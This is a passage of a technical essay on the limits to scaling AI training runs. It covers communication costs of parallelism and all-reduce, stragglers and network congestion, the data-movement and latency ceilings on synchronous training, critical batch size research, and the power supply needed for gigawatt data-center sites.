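Tensor parallelism belongs on the innermost layer. In the earlier example of a GPT-2-sized model on eight GPUs, the chips must sum 50 megabytes after every 1.5 milliseconds of work. Each GPU sends about 88 megabytes to compute the sum, which takes 0.1 milliseconds over NVLink but 1.8 milliseconds through a 50 GB/s network card. The chips cannot continue without the result, so using the slower network would more than double the time for the forward pass.

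Expert and pipeline parallelism come next. Si and colleagues describe the messages in both as medium-sized and only partly hidden behind computation. Keeping expert parallelism close to the center matters more because its exchanges are all-to-all. At Meta, pipeline messages often cross between racks and sometimes between zones. Data parallelism goes outermost, since its one large exchange per update can run mostly in the background.

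*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of different ways to split training across GPUs on four European supercomputers. With plain data parallelism, efficiency fell by 10–30% each time the number of GPUs doubled, in some cases to less than half at 64 GPUs. Jobs that combined data, pipeline and tensor parallelism, with each tensor group inside one server, mostly kept more than 80% of their efficiency between 256 and 1,024 GPUs. Part of that gap arose because the combined jobs trained a much larger model, which gave the GPUs more computation to overlap with communication.

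The tests probably also overstate how much communication in general slows training. The benchmark sent real messages but replaced the arithmetic with timed pauses, and real training software took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark on the one server where Raffi and colleagues compared them.

Communication in the background also slows computation. NCCL normally moves data with the same GPU processors that multiply matrices. In a test by He and colleagues on one B200 server, a 144-megabyte transfer slowed simultaneous matrix multiplications by 33% with NCCL's older method, 6% with a newer one and 4% when separate copying hardware moved the data. Complete training runs gained less from the copying hardware, up to 3.5% with sharded data parallelism and up to 15% with pipeline parallelism. The copying hardware also made small messages slower.

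### The cost of an all-reduce

The simplest efficient all-reduce arranges n chips in a ring and cuts the S bytes of data on each chip into n pieces. At every step, each chip sends one piece to the next chip and adds the piece it receives to its own. After n − 1 steps, each chip holds one piece of the complete sum. The chips then pass these finished pieces around the ring in another n − 1 steps. With a bandwidth of W bytes per second and a latency of ℓ per hop, this takes

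T = 2(n − 1)/n × S/W + 2(n − 1)ℓ ≈ 2S/W + 2(n − 1)ℓ

The first term hardly changes as the ring grows, so rings suit large messages. The second term grows in proportion to the number of chips. Sending 4 GB of gradients at 50 GB/s takes 0.16 seconds in a ring of any size. At 10 microseconds per hop, latency adds 0.02 seconds with 1,000 chips, 0.16 seconds with 8,000 and 2 seconds with 100,000. Two seconds would be a tenth of a normal training step in Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs. In the 100,000-chip ring, each piece is only 40 kilobytes and takes 0.8 microseconds to send, so the links are idle more than nine-tenths of the time.

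No developer needs a ring that large, because only the replicas have to sum their gradients, and Llama 3 405B had 128 replicas. Latency still matters in smaller rings because developers split the gradients into many messages, so that the first can be sent before the backward pass ends. For a 25-megabyte message among 128 chips, the bandwidth term is 1 millisecond and the latency term is 2.5 milliseconds. *SHORTCUT* (2025) attributes the move away from rings in large deployments to this kind of delay.

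Trees need far fewer steps than rings. Chips pass partial sums up the tree to a root, and the total travels back down. This takes about 2 log₂ n steps for n chips, so 100,000 chips need about 33 steps, or a third of a millisecond. However, links near the root can become bottlenecks, so Avesani and colleagues recommend trees for small messages and rings for large ones.

Recursive halving and doubling combines few steps with even traffic. Each chip first swaps half of its data with a partner, and each of the two adds up the half it keeps. It then swaps a quarter with a different partner, then an eighth, until it holds 1/n of the complete sum. The same exchanges in reverse order distribute the result. Since the amounts halve each time, a chip still sends only about 2S bytes in total:

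T ≈ 2S/W + 2ℓ log₂ n

*PCCL* (2025) notes that the method sends the minimum amount of data when n is a power of two. Meta added a version to its own library that uses nearby partners for the largest exchanges and more distant ones as the amounts shrink, so that little data crosses the outer layers.

Hierarchical schemes treat fast and slow links separately. For N servers with G GPUs each, *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) describes NCCL's version, a chain inside each server and a tree between servers, with the formula

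T ≈ 2(G − 1)ℓ(inside) + 2 log₂(N) ℓ(between) + 2S/W

*Inference economics of language models* (2025) derives the delay from NCCL's source code as the sum of a fixed 6.8 microseconds, 1.2 microseconds for each GPU in a server after the first, and 10 microseconds times log₂ of the number of servers. For 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, the total is about 150 microseconds, compared with 2 seconds for the ring.

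A hierarchy can also reduce traffic on the slow links. If the eight GPUs in a server all have gradients for the same parameters, they can first sum them over NVLink so that each GPU holds one eighth of the result. Each GPU then sends only that eighth through its own network card. In the 4 GB example, this cuts the bandwidth term from 0.16 to about 0.03 seconds. *Configurable and Hierarchical Allreduce* (2026) refines such schemes by keeping the data in an order the next stage can use directly.

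With these methods, latency does not prevent an all-reduce from spanning hundreds of thousands of chips. But latency still sets a minimum time for every training step, which is the basis of the theoretical "latency wall".

### Keeping distant links busy

Meta's NCCLX library addresses another effect of latency. Standard NCCL copies data into small buffers and sends it in chunks, which were 128 to 512 kilobytes in Meta's pipeline traffic. The receiver has to signal that it is ready for more, and that signal is subject to the same network delay as the data. A 512-kilobyte chunk takes about 10 microseconds to send at 50 GB/s. If the sender had only one chunk in transit at a time and waited another 10 microseconds for each signal, the link would carry data at half its full rate.

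NCCLX skips the buffers and, after a single signal, transfers data directly from one GPU's memory to another's. Meta found that this alone did not perform well, because the cards could send so much data at once that it piled up in the switches. The library therefore limits how much data can be in transit, with a higher limit for distant GPUs because longer paths hold more data. Together with better load balancing and retuned switches, this reduced the data waiting in switches tenfold compared with Llama 3 training.

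Si and colleagues report that NCCLX shortened training steps for Llama 4 models by up to 12% compared with NCCL, and also sped up network start-up. A 12% shorter step allows 14% more steps in the same time. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the software change could therefore have the same effect as adding up to about 14,000 GPUs.

### Stragglers and congestion

A straggler is a slow chip or link that holds up the rest of the job. Small delays matter more as a cluster grows, an effect that *When Scaling Fails* (Gopalan and Ali, 2026) calls synchronization amplification. If each chip has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being late in a given step, a job on 1,000 chips is late in 1% of steps, and a job on 100,000 chips is late in 63%.

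A slow link also directly slows an all-reduce. In a ring, nearly every piece of data has to cross that link, so the whole ring slows to its speed. *MCCL* simulated 16 GPUs and found that cutting the bandwidth of one GPU's link by 50–88% slowed every fixed communication schedule to the speed of that link. Recalculating the schedule for the damaged network made the exchange up to 7.1 times faster.

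Slowdowns in real clusters range from severe to barely noticeable. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a job on about 4,000 GPUs whose step time suddenly rose from 4 seconds to more than 200. The software traced the problem to slow servers in two of the job's many replicas, and training returned to normal after they were removed. In a 16-GPU job in *NIXT* (2026), one slow server cut the average bandwidth of the main exchange by a factor of three to four. In *Guard* (2026), fixing degraded network paths shortened a job's steps only from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds.

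Slow parts are harder to find than broken ones because they often produce no error message, so slowdowns can last a long time. *MCCL* cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by congestion, and faulty hardware can slow a job for longer. Slowdowns are also common. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which slow components affected 59% of jobs using 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed their completion by 35% on average.

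A better network would not fix all of these slowdowns. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) found that slow computation wasted the most resources, while communication had little effect. Most steps of a slow job were about equally slow, which suggests lasting causes rather than brief disturbances. According to Lablup's summary of the study, stragglers wasted 10.4% of all GPU hours, mainly because pipeline stages had unequal work and programs paused to free memory.

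Congestion occurs when several transfers compete for the same link. Conventional Ethernet assigns each transfer to a roughly random path and keeps it there, so two large transfers can share one link while others are empty. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) found in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* that such collisions roughly halved the bandwidth of a ring all-reduce on 64 GPUs.

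OpenAI and Microsoft developed the MRC protocol with several chip companies to avoid this. MRC spreads the packets of each transfer over more than 100 paths, stops using a path as soon as that path loses a packet, and tests it before using it again. OpenAI has trained its recent frontier models with MRC. During one job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical transceiver, the part that converts electrical signals into light, repeatedly interrupted the links of three servers out of roughly 12,500. The whole job slowed by about 25% for a minute but did not stop. If the transceiver on a network card fails, the job still crashes.

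Nvidia's Spectrum-X also spreads packets over many paths, but its switches choose the path. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, trained a version of DeepSeek-V3 on 16 servers while 16 others flooded the network with traffic. Each training step took 668 milliseconds on Spectrum-X, practically the same as without the extra traffic. On conventional Ethernet, the extra traffic lengthened steps from 735 milliseconds to 1.18 seconds. In a separate test under heavy load, 99% of messages arrived within 8–9 microseconds on Spectrum-X, compared with about 13 on conventional Ethernet. Nvidia, which sells Spectrum-X, compared it only with conventional Ethernet. MRC also outperforms conventional Ethernet, so the results do not show which of the two newer systems is better.

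Operators can also reduce congestion by placing a job's servers close together. Raffi and colleagues measured slowdowns in expert-parallel jobs on about 1,000 GPUs of the Leonardo supercomputer. The average slowdown reached 65% when the scheduler scattered a job over more than ten groups of servers, but there was none when the job fit into three. On JUPITER, assigning four servers per switch reduced the average slowdown of 224-GPU jobs from 15% to 5%. Both supercomputers run many users' jobs at once. A cluster dedicated to one training run has no competing users, but the run's own exchanges can still interfere with one another.

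### Larger racks and flatter networks

Connecting more chips with the fastest links can reduce this overhead. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs this way. Each GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, so any two GPUs are one switch apart. The total NVLink bandwidth is 130 TB/s. Tensor-parallel and expert-parallel groups can therefore grow well beyond eight GPUs without using the slower network.

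Congestion nearly disappears inside such a rack. When Raffi and colleagues ran several jobs on one at once, the jobs slowed one another by less than 1.5%, with rare exceptions of up to 4%. But faster chips offset part of this gain. The efficiency of plain data parallelism fell to 80–85% on 32 to 64 of the rack's GPUs, probably because they finish their arithmetic so quickly that the gradient exchange has little time to overlap with it.

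Google's much larger Ironwood pods use optical switches to combine racks for a job. *PCCL* and *SHORTCUT* explore faster optical switching that would change the connections for individual all-reduces, so that each chip could link directly to the chips it exchanges data with. This would help only if changing the connections took less time than it saved.

Outside the rack, operators can use two layers of switches instead of three. Araujo and colleagues describe a design that splits each 800-gigabit network card into eight 100-gigabit ports and connects each port to a separate network, or plane. A current switch handles 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports at 800 gigabits or 512 at 100. If each switch in the lower layer uses half of its 512 ports for GPUs, two layers can connect 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs at full bandwidth. Three layers of 64-port switches can connect only 65,536. The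 two-layer design needs two-thirds as many optical parts and three-fifths as many switches as a three-layer network.

It also shortens the longest path to three switches. In a test on one such cluster, a tiny message took 5.09 microseconds between GPUs on the same switch and 6.54 microseconds across both layers, an increase of 28%. This is not directly comparable with Meta's sevenfold increase between racks, because Meta does not give absolute latencies and the fixed delays at each end may account for different shares of the total. The test still suggests that, apart from the delay due to distance, much of the latency in a large cluster depends on the network's design.

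Optical transceivers remain a weak point, as the 50,000-GPU job showed. Co-packaged optics convert electrical signals to light next to the switch chip instead of in a plug-in module, which could reduce the power needed for the conversion and remove some of the parts that fail.

The number of ports on a switch is unlikely to limit cluster size soon. Khashab and colleagues calculate that a network with several planes and three layers of switches could connect up to 16 million endpoints. However, the third layer would bring back some of the latency and cost that the two-layer design avoids.

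## Theoretical ceilings on a synchronous run

Network switches can connect millions of chips, but each training step contains a limited amount of arithmetic to divide among them. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates two limits for a three-month run. Beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the chips spend so much time moving data that utilization falls. Beyond about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, the run cannot finish in three months with any number of chips. Epoch AI, which published the analysis in November 2024, expected developers to reach the first limit in around three years.

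### Why larger runs cut the work into smaller pieces

The model treats a neural network as a stack of layers with two matrix multiplications each, because such multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in a Transformer. It also assumes the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Under this law, a given amount of compute achieves the best result with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Each token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs

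total FLOP = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

A model ten times as large therefore needs 100 times the compute, and 100 times as many chips to finish in the same time. But if the batch size stays the same, each step contains only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step.

Smaller shares are less efficient because arithmetic shrinks faster than data movement. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ FLOP, but the chip must move only 3d² numbers, for the two inputs and the result. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth and the data to a quarter. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 600 FLOP in the time it needs to move one byte to or from its memory, so its arithmetic units stay busy only if the matrices have at least about 900 rows and columns.

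The network between servers requires much larger pieces. Take an eight-GPU H100 server as a single unit that performs C FLOP per second and receives W numbers per second over the network. It holds an m × m slice of each weight matrix in a layer and processes k tokens at a time. In one forward and backward pass through the layer, it performs 12m²k FLOP and receives about 8mk numbers. The arithmetic takes at least as long as the communication if

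m ≥ 2C / (3W)

For the H100 server, the minimum slice is about 26,400 rows by 26,400 columns. A Falcon-180B weight matrix with 12,288 rows and 49,152 columns has fewer entries than that, so splitting it over several servers would waste time. Memory speed also limits k, the number of tokens per pass, to a minimum of about 590. With fewer tokens, the server does too little computation to justify the time it takes to read and write the gradient sums it keeps in memory.

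These minimum sizes determine how many servers a run can keep busy. There can be one pipeline stage per layer, and each layer can be cut into m × m slices. To keep all the stages working, about twice as many groups of k tokens as there are layers must be in the pipeline, which limits the number of replicas. Multiplying the three numbers gives

servers = B × N / (4 × n_layer × m² × k)

where B is the batch size and n_layer the number of layers. If these servers run at full speed for a time t_train and their output equals 120N², the largest model they can train efficiently has

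N = B × C × t_train / (480 × n_layer × m² × k)

With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months, this comes to about 13 trillion parameters, or 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph obtained the same figure from a more detailed simulation, which searched for the best combination of parallelism methods at each size. They put the limit where utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The limit was slightly higher for the older, slower A100, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because arithmetic speed increased more than memory and network bandwidth from the A100 to the H100.

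Past this limit, adding GPUs still speeds up training but lowers utilization. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilization typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. If it follows the cube root, using eight times as many GPUs halves utilization and makes training four times as fast.

A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months would need about 2.6 million H100s, even if they all ran at peak speed. Hardware failures would probably limit the run before it reached that size. At the failure rates discussed earlier, adding GPUs to a synchronous job stops helping at 600,000 to 1 million GPUs, even with Meta's fault-tolerant method. The data-movement model doesn't account for this limit because it assumes that GPUs never fail.

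The limit also depends heavily on network bandwidth, which enters the formula for N through m². Because compute grows with N², doubling the bandwidth between servers raises the limit 16-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered a system that connects H100 servers by NVLink, with 4.5 times the usual bandwidth. The slices become small enough for the weights to stay in on-chip memory, and limited bandwidth would not lower utilization until 10^34 FLOP, though latency would do so at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

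Larger racks have a similar effect. The minimum values of m and k depend only on the ratios of arithmetic speed to bandwidth, while C counts all the GPUs in the unit. If 72-GPU racks replaced eight-GPU servers and those ratios stayed the same, N would rise ninefold and the limit 81-fold, to about 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP. Real racks gain less because newer GPUs are faster relative to their network cards. Doubling a GPU's speed without a faster network cuts the limit to a quarter, even if its memory keeps pace. The limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP therefore applies to the eight-GPU servers of 2024, and racks such as the NVL72 have probably raised it roughly tenfold.

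### The latency wall

Adding chips cannot shorten a chain of operations that must happen one after another. Training has two such chains: the steps of the run and the layers within each step.

Epoch AI derives the limit in three steps. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so with B tokens per batch it takes 20N/B steps. A run of length t_train therefore allows each step at most

t_train × B / (20N)

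Each layer has two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two rounds of them in the backward pass. Tensor parallelism adds an exchange between chips after each one. If a multiplication and its exchange together take at least t_latency, a step takes at least 4 × n_layer × t_latency. The run can finish on time only if

N ≤ t_train × B / (80 × n_layer × t_latency)

In a three-month run with 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has just under 400 trillion parameters. Training it takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, in 1.8 billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each. Steps took 20 seconds in Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, and at that rate three months would allow only about 390,000 of them.

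About half of the 9 microseconds comes from the GPU and half from the network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, no matter how small the matrices were. A network exchange takes a similar time if its latency does not grow with the number of participants. A single multiplication takes 1 to 10 milliseconds in current runs, so these delays hardly matter yet.

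Latency starts to reduce utilization at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, or a ninth of the wall. Above that size, the developer can no longer use a pipeline schedule that keeps all the GPUs busy and has to choose one that finishes each step as early as possible. At the wall, additional GPUs contribute nothing, so utilization falls in inverse proportion to the total number of GPUs.

Cost would limit a run well before it reached the wall at 2 × 10^31 FLOP. At September 2024 rental prices of about $3.50 per hour for an H100, a run one-twentieth that size, 10^30 FLOP, would cost more than a trillion dollars.

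### How the assumptions move the wall

Since compute grows with the square of N, the ceiling depends on the square of nearly every quantity in the formula. A batch ten times as large allows a model ten times as large, which takes a hundred times the compute. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Ceiling in FLOP | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's values | 2 × 10^31 | |
| Batch of 40 million tokens instead of 4 million | 2 × 10^33 | × 100 |
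| Latency of 0.9 microseconds instead of 9 | 2 × 10^33 | × 100 |
| Latency of 20 microseconds | 3 × 10^30 | ÷ 5 |
| 60 layers instead of 120 | 6 × 10^31 | × 4 |
| Run of six months instead of three | 6 × 10^31 | × 4 |
| Run of one month | 2 × 10^30 | ÷ 9 |
| 60 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 5 × 10^30 | ÷ 3 |

**Latency.** Nine microseconds is optimistic for existing software. Under the formula given earlier for Nvidia's NCCL library, an all-reduce among the eight GPUs of one server takes about 15 microseconds, and the multiplication brings the total to about 20. Better software could remove much of this delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think 0.9 microseconds is about the best that anything like present technology could achieve, because it is only a few times as long as a single memory access. There is little reason to expect a latency that low soon, since according to Epoch AI, latency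 has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

Lower latency also does little for utilization unless bandwidth improves too. In the simulations, utilization fell once a run reached 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Cutting all latencies to a tenth raised that threshold to 10^29 FLOP, connecting all GPUs at NVLink speed raised it to 4 × 10^29, and doing both raised it to 5 × 10^31.

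**Run length.** Training runs rarely last more than six months, because hardware and training methods become outdated and developers don't want to release an obsolete model. This is a commercial limit, and developers can loosen it by releasing a model and then training it further. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion thread, Vladimir Nesov infers from published training curves that OpenAI and Anthropic probably do this. If so, training can last longer in total than the time between releases, though the later stages still start from older design choices, such as the model's size and shape.

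With a fixed batch size and depth, the wall limits the number of training steps, and therefore limits training to about 7 × 10^15 tokens. The model's size then depends on the number of tokens per parameter. A developer could get past the wall by training a larger model on fewer tokens per parameter, but Epoch AI considers this implausible because the extra compute would improve the model less.

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this trade-off between compute and time. If training time depends only on the number of steps, as it nearly does at the latency wall, large models trained on few tokens reach a given quality soonest, though they use more FLOP. A developer who cared more about speed than cost might therefore accept the extra compute. Many developers instead train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run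 afterward. This choice lowers the ceiling.

**Depth.** Larger models usually have more layers. From the models in the Chinchilla study, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that the number of layers grows as

n_layer ≈ 3.67 × (N / 10^6)^0.27

A model with 400 trillion parameters would have more than 750 layers under this rule. With a batch of 4 million tokens, that depth would lower the wall roughly 40-fold. The calculation with 120 layers works only because the batch size is also supposed to grow at about the same rate as the depth, so the two effects nearly cancel.

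The rule describes what one group of researchers did without testing whether it was the best choice. If models could stay at 120 layers while batches grew as expected, the formula would put the wall at about 10^35 FLOP. A wide, shallow model might perform worse than a deep one of the same size, and there is little published research on how much worse.

### How large a batch can usefully be

Increasing the batch size is the most promising way past both limits, and batch size is also the assumption researchers have since learned the most about. A larger batch helps because the gradient from a sample of text is an estimate of the gradient over all text. Doubling a small batch makes the estimate more precise, so the model can learn roughly as much in half the steps. Once the estimate is precise enough, additional tokens in the batch are mostly redundant.

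Bergsma and colleagues describe the cost with a formula from earlier research at OpenAI. If D_min is the smallest number of tokens with which a model can reach a certain quality, then training with batch size B takes

tokens = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

where B_crit is the critical batch size. Dividing by B gives the number of steps:

steps = D_min / B + D_min / B_crit

The second term does not shrink as the batch grows, so training needs a minimum number of steps however large the batch is. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. With a batch ten times larger, it takes 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum tokens. The tenfold larger batch in the table above therefore raises the useful ceiling a hundredfold only if the critical batch size also rises tenfold.

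Until 2024, the main theory linked the critical batch size to how good the model already is. A nearly perfect model differs only slightly from the true distribution of text, so it takes more text to tell how it should improve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this to derive a critical batch size that grows with the sixth root of training compute. They said the question of how the critical batch size scales had received little attention given how crucial it is.

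Zhang, Morwani and colleagues measured the critical batch size in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), published days before Epoch AI's article. They trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each needed to reach a target quality at different batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which training takes 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict.

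Larger models normally train on more text, so the researchers varied the two separately. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 3 billion tokens, the critical batch size barely changed. When they trained a model with 302 million parameters on more tokens, it rose with roughly the square root of the amount of data. In the version of the result that Epoch AI used, with D as the number of training tokens,

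B_crit = 17.75 × D^0.47

In 2025, Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras ran hundreds of training runs with a different dataset, definition and training settings. They also found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data and does not depend on model size. The agreement makes the square-root rule fairly credible for models of up to a few billion parameters.

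Under the Chinchilla law, data grows with the square root of compute, so the critical batch size grows with roughly the fourth root of compute, faster than the sixth root in the original model. The table shows the effect for H100 servers. The most optimistic law comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

| Source of the batch-size law | Batch size grows with compute to the power of | Utilization falls beyond |
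|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline | 0.17 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.24 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| DeepSeek | 0.33 | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

The results of Bergsma and colleagues support the middle row, because their exponent is close enough to that of Zhang and colleagues to give a similar limit. They also weaken the case for the last row, because DeepSeek's law describes the batch size that gives the best final result and does not separate the effect of data from that of model size. Bergsma and colleagues found that this best batch size grew only as about the 0.2 power of compute.

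The latency wall also moves, to about 3 × 10^34 FLOP with the law of Zhang and colleagues and the growth in depth from the Chinchilla models, compared with about 7 × 10^31 under Epoch AI's own growth assumptions. This calculation extrapolates the law far beyond the experiments, to a run with batches of 3 billion tokens and more than ten million times as much data as a compute-optimal run of the largest model tested. An error of 0.05 in the exponent would change the batch size at the wall about sevenfold. The calculation still shows that the original figure of 2 × 10^31 depends on a batch size that later experiments suggest is too small.

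Developers can also train faster by accepting more wasted tokens. According to the token formula, raising the overhead from the 20% used by Zhang and colleagues to the 100% used by Bergsma and colleagues takes a batch five times as large and two-thirds more tokens, but cuts the number of steps by two-thirds. Going further has little effect, because at most half of the remaining steps can be eliminated.

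Both groups used versions of Adam, the standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates). A different optimizer could have a higher critical batch size. Second-order optimizers also estimate how the gradient changes as the parameters move, so each step could make more use of a precise gradient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought such methods might greatly increase batch sizes but doubted they would be practical for the largest runs, because the full calculation requires too much computation and the approximations can be unstable. Any optimizer that doubled the usable batch size without wasting data would raise the latency wall at least fourfold.

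A mixture-of-experts model with eight equally sized experts per layer, of which each token uses one, needs an eighth of the arithmetic per token of an ordinary model of the same size. If it still trains on 20 tokens per parameter, it takes the same number of steps and reaches the wall at an eighth of the compute. The simulations assumed that the batch size grows with the square root of the number of experts, which exactly cancels this reduction. Under that assumption, the point where utilization falls on H100 servers rose to 7 × 10^28 FLOP. But if the critical batch size depends only on the amount of data, adding experts would not by itself allow larger batches. The experiments that support this rule did not establish whether it holds for mixture-of-experts models.

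Zhang and colleagues enlarged a model from 151 million to 604 million parameters in two ways, by doubling its width and by quadrupling its depth, and the critical batch size rose equally in both cases. A developer who chose width over depth to avoid latency would therefore not have to give up large batches.

### Where the largest runs stand

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known model had taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. The limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP was 400 times higher, and training compute would take about four years to reach it at that rate, somewhat longer than the "around 3 years" in the article. On the same trend, the largest run would have reached about 10^27 FLOP by late 2026.

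The leading models that Anthropic has since described are well below that. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text (backslashN).

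"Most" does not rule out larger runs. In the same thread, Nesov suggests that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and he uses 3 × 10^26 as a working figure for Fable 5.0. He guesses that a larger model, whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. These guesses are uncertain, because Nesov had also assumed 3 × 10^26 for the smaller Opus 4 models and lowered that estimate after Anthropic's statement. Other companies may also have trained larger models than Anthropic.

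| Run | FLOP | Distance to 2 × 10^28 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known model in late 2024 (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10^25 | 400-fold |
| Upper bound for most Claude models of 2026 (Kaplan) | 10^26 | 200-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (Nesov's working figure) | 3 × 10^26 | 67-fold |
| Anthropic's next large model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 13-fold |

If the largest run today is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and growth resumes at four- to fivefold a year, developers will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in the second half of 2029. If the largest run is instead 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in early 2027, the same growth rate would get them there in the second half of 2028. Epoch AI's article forecast 2 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027, which would require a 13-fold increase within a year even from the larger starting point.

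By then the limit will probably be higher too. Larger racks and the newer batch-size results each raise it by a factor of ten or more, although the combined gain may be less than the product of the two, because latency starts to reduce utilization instead. Data movement does not explain why training runs have grown more slowly than the 2024 trend, because runs of 10^26 or even 10^27 FLOP are still too small for either limit to affect them.

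## Supplying gigawatts of power to one site

The more chips a developer puts on one site, the harder it is to supply them with electricity. According to Epoch AI's 2025 article *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, 10 gigawatts could run about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilization, this cluster would complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. No US power plant can produce 10 gigawatts, and the largest AI site of late 2026 has less than a fifth of that.

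### How much power a chip needs

Published figures for the same site can differ by 20–40% because some are for IT power and others are for total site power. IT power is the capacity available to chips, servers and network equipment. Total site power also includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI assumes that peak total power is 1.2 times IT power for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for most others. Companies and utilities often announce total power, and their figures are often for the finished campus.

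Epoch AI's 10 gigawatts is total power. The article's building costs imply about 7.5 gigawatts of IT power, or 2 kilowatts per GPU. Figures from a SpaceX stock market filing, cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, give a similar amount per GPU. The first 110,000 GB200 GPUs at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Memphis had about 210 megawatts for their servers, or 1.9 kilowatts each.

Failures can limit the size of a single synchronous job before the site runs out of power. Beyond 600,000 to 1 million GPUs, failures cancel the benefit of making the job larger. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, that many GPUs need 1.2 to 2 gigawatts of IT power, and the largest site already has slightly more than 1.2 gigawatts.

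The same power also supports more computing each year. Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that computing per watt at the record sites grows by about 40% a year. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and Colossus 2 has about 1,180. The buildings that Microsoft plans to add to its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by 2028 should have about 2,400.

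### From the power plant to the chip

Few existing power plants have a gigawatt to spare. The most unused capacity Epoch AI found at a single US gas plant was about 800 megawatts, at Rock Springs in Maryland. That plant runs only when local demand peaks and generates 2% of what it could in a year. A site that needs more power than this has to draw on several plants or wait for new ones.

Whole regions are short of generation too. PJM, which operates the grid in parts of the eastern and midwestern US, holds auctions to pay power plants in advance to be available. The auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement, according to PJM figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*.

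The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the US, with two 765-kilovolt circuits, carry about 6–7 gigawatts over long distances. A 10-gigawatt campus supplied only by the grid would therefore need at least two such corridors, even if no other customer used them. This limit applies to the existing US grid. China, India and the EU have built high-voltage direct-current lines, some of which carry more than 10 gigawatts. John Ketchum, the head of the utility NextEra, said in 2024 that some US sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work".

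Before a large customer connects, the utility or grid operator studies whether the new demand would overload the grid and what it would have to build. In the US, requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months, according to Epoch AI's 2025 article. SpaceX had its first chips running at Colossus 2 less than eight months after it began clearing land. Getting a grid connection can therefore take several times as long as putting up the first buildings.

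US regulators are trying to shorten the wait. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found that the major grid operators' rules for connecting large customers appeared inadequate for data centers (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026). FERC's orders put the operators on a "short leash" but did less than the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026). In November, PJM proposed to study new customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). This would remove years of paperwork, but new lines and plants would still take time to build.

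Large transformers in on-site substations reduce the voltage for the buildings. Developers can add substations in stages. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* describes satellite images that show separate substations for the second and third buildings and another for the northern part of the campus. A late transformer can delay the buildings that depend on it, but substations do not limit how many buildings a campus can have.

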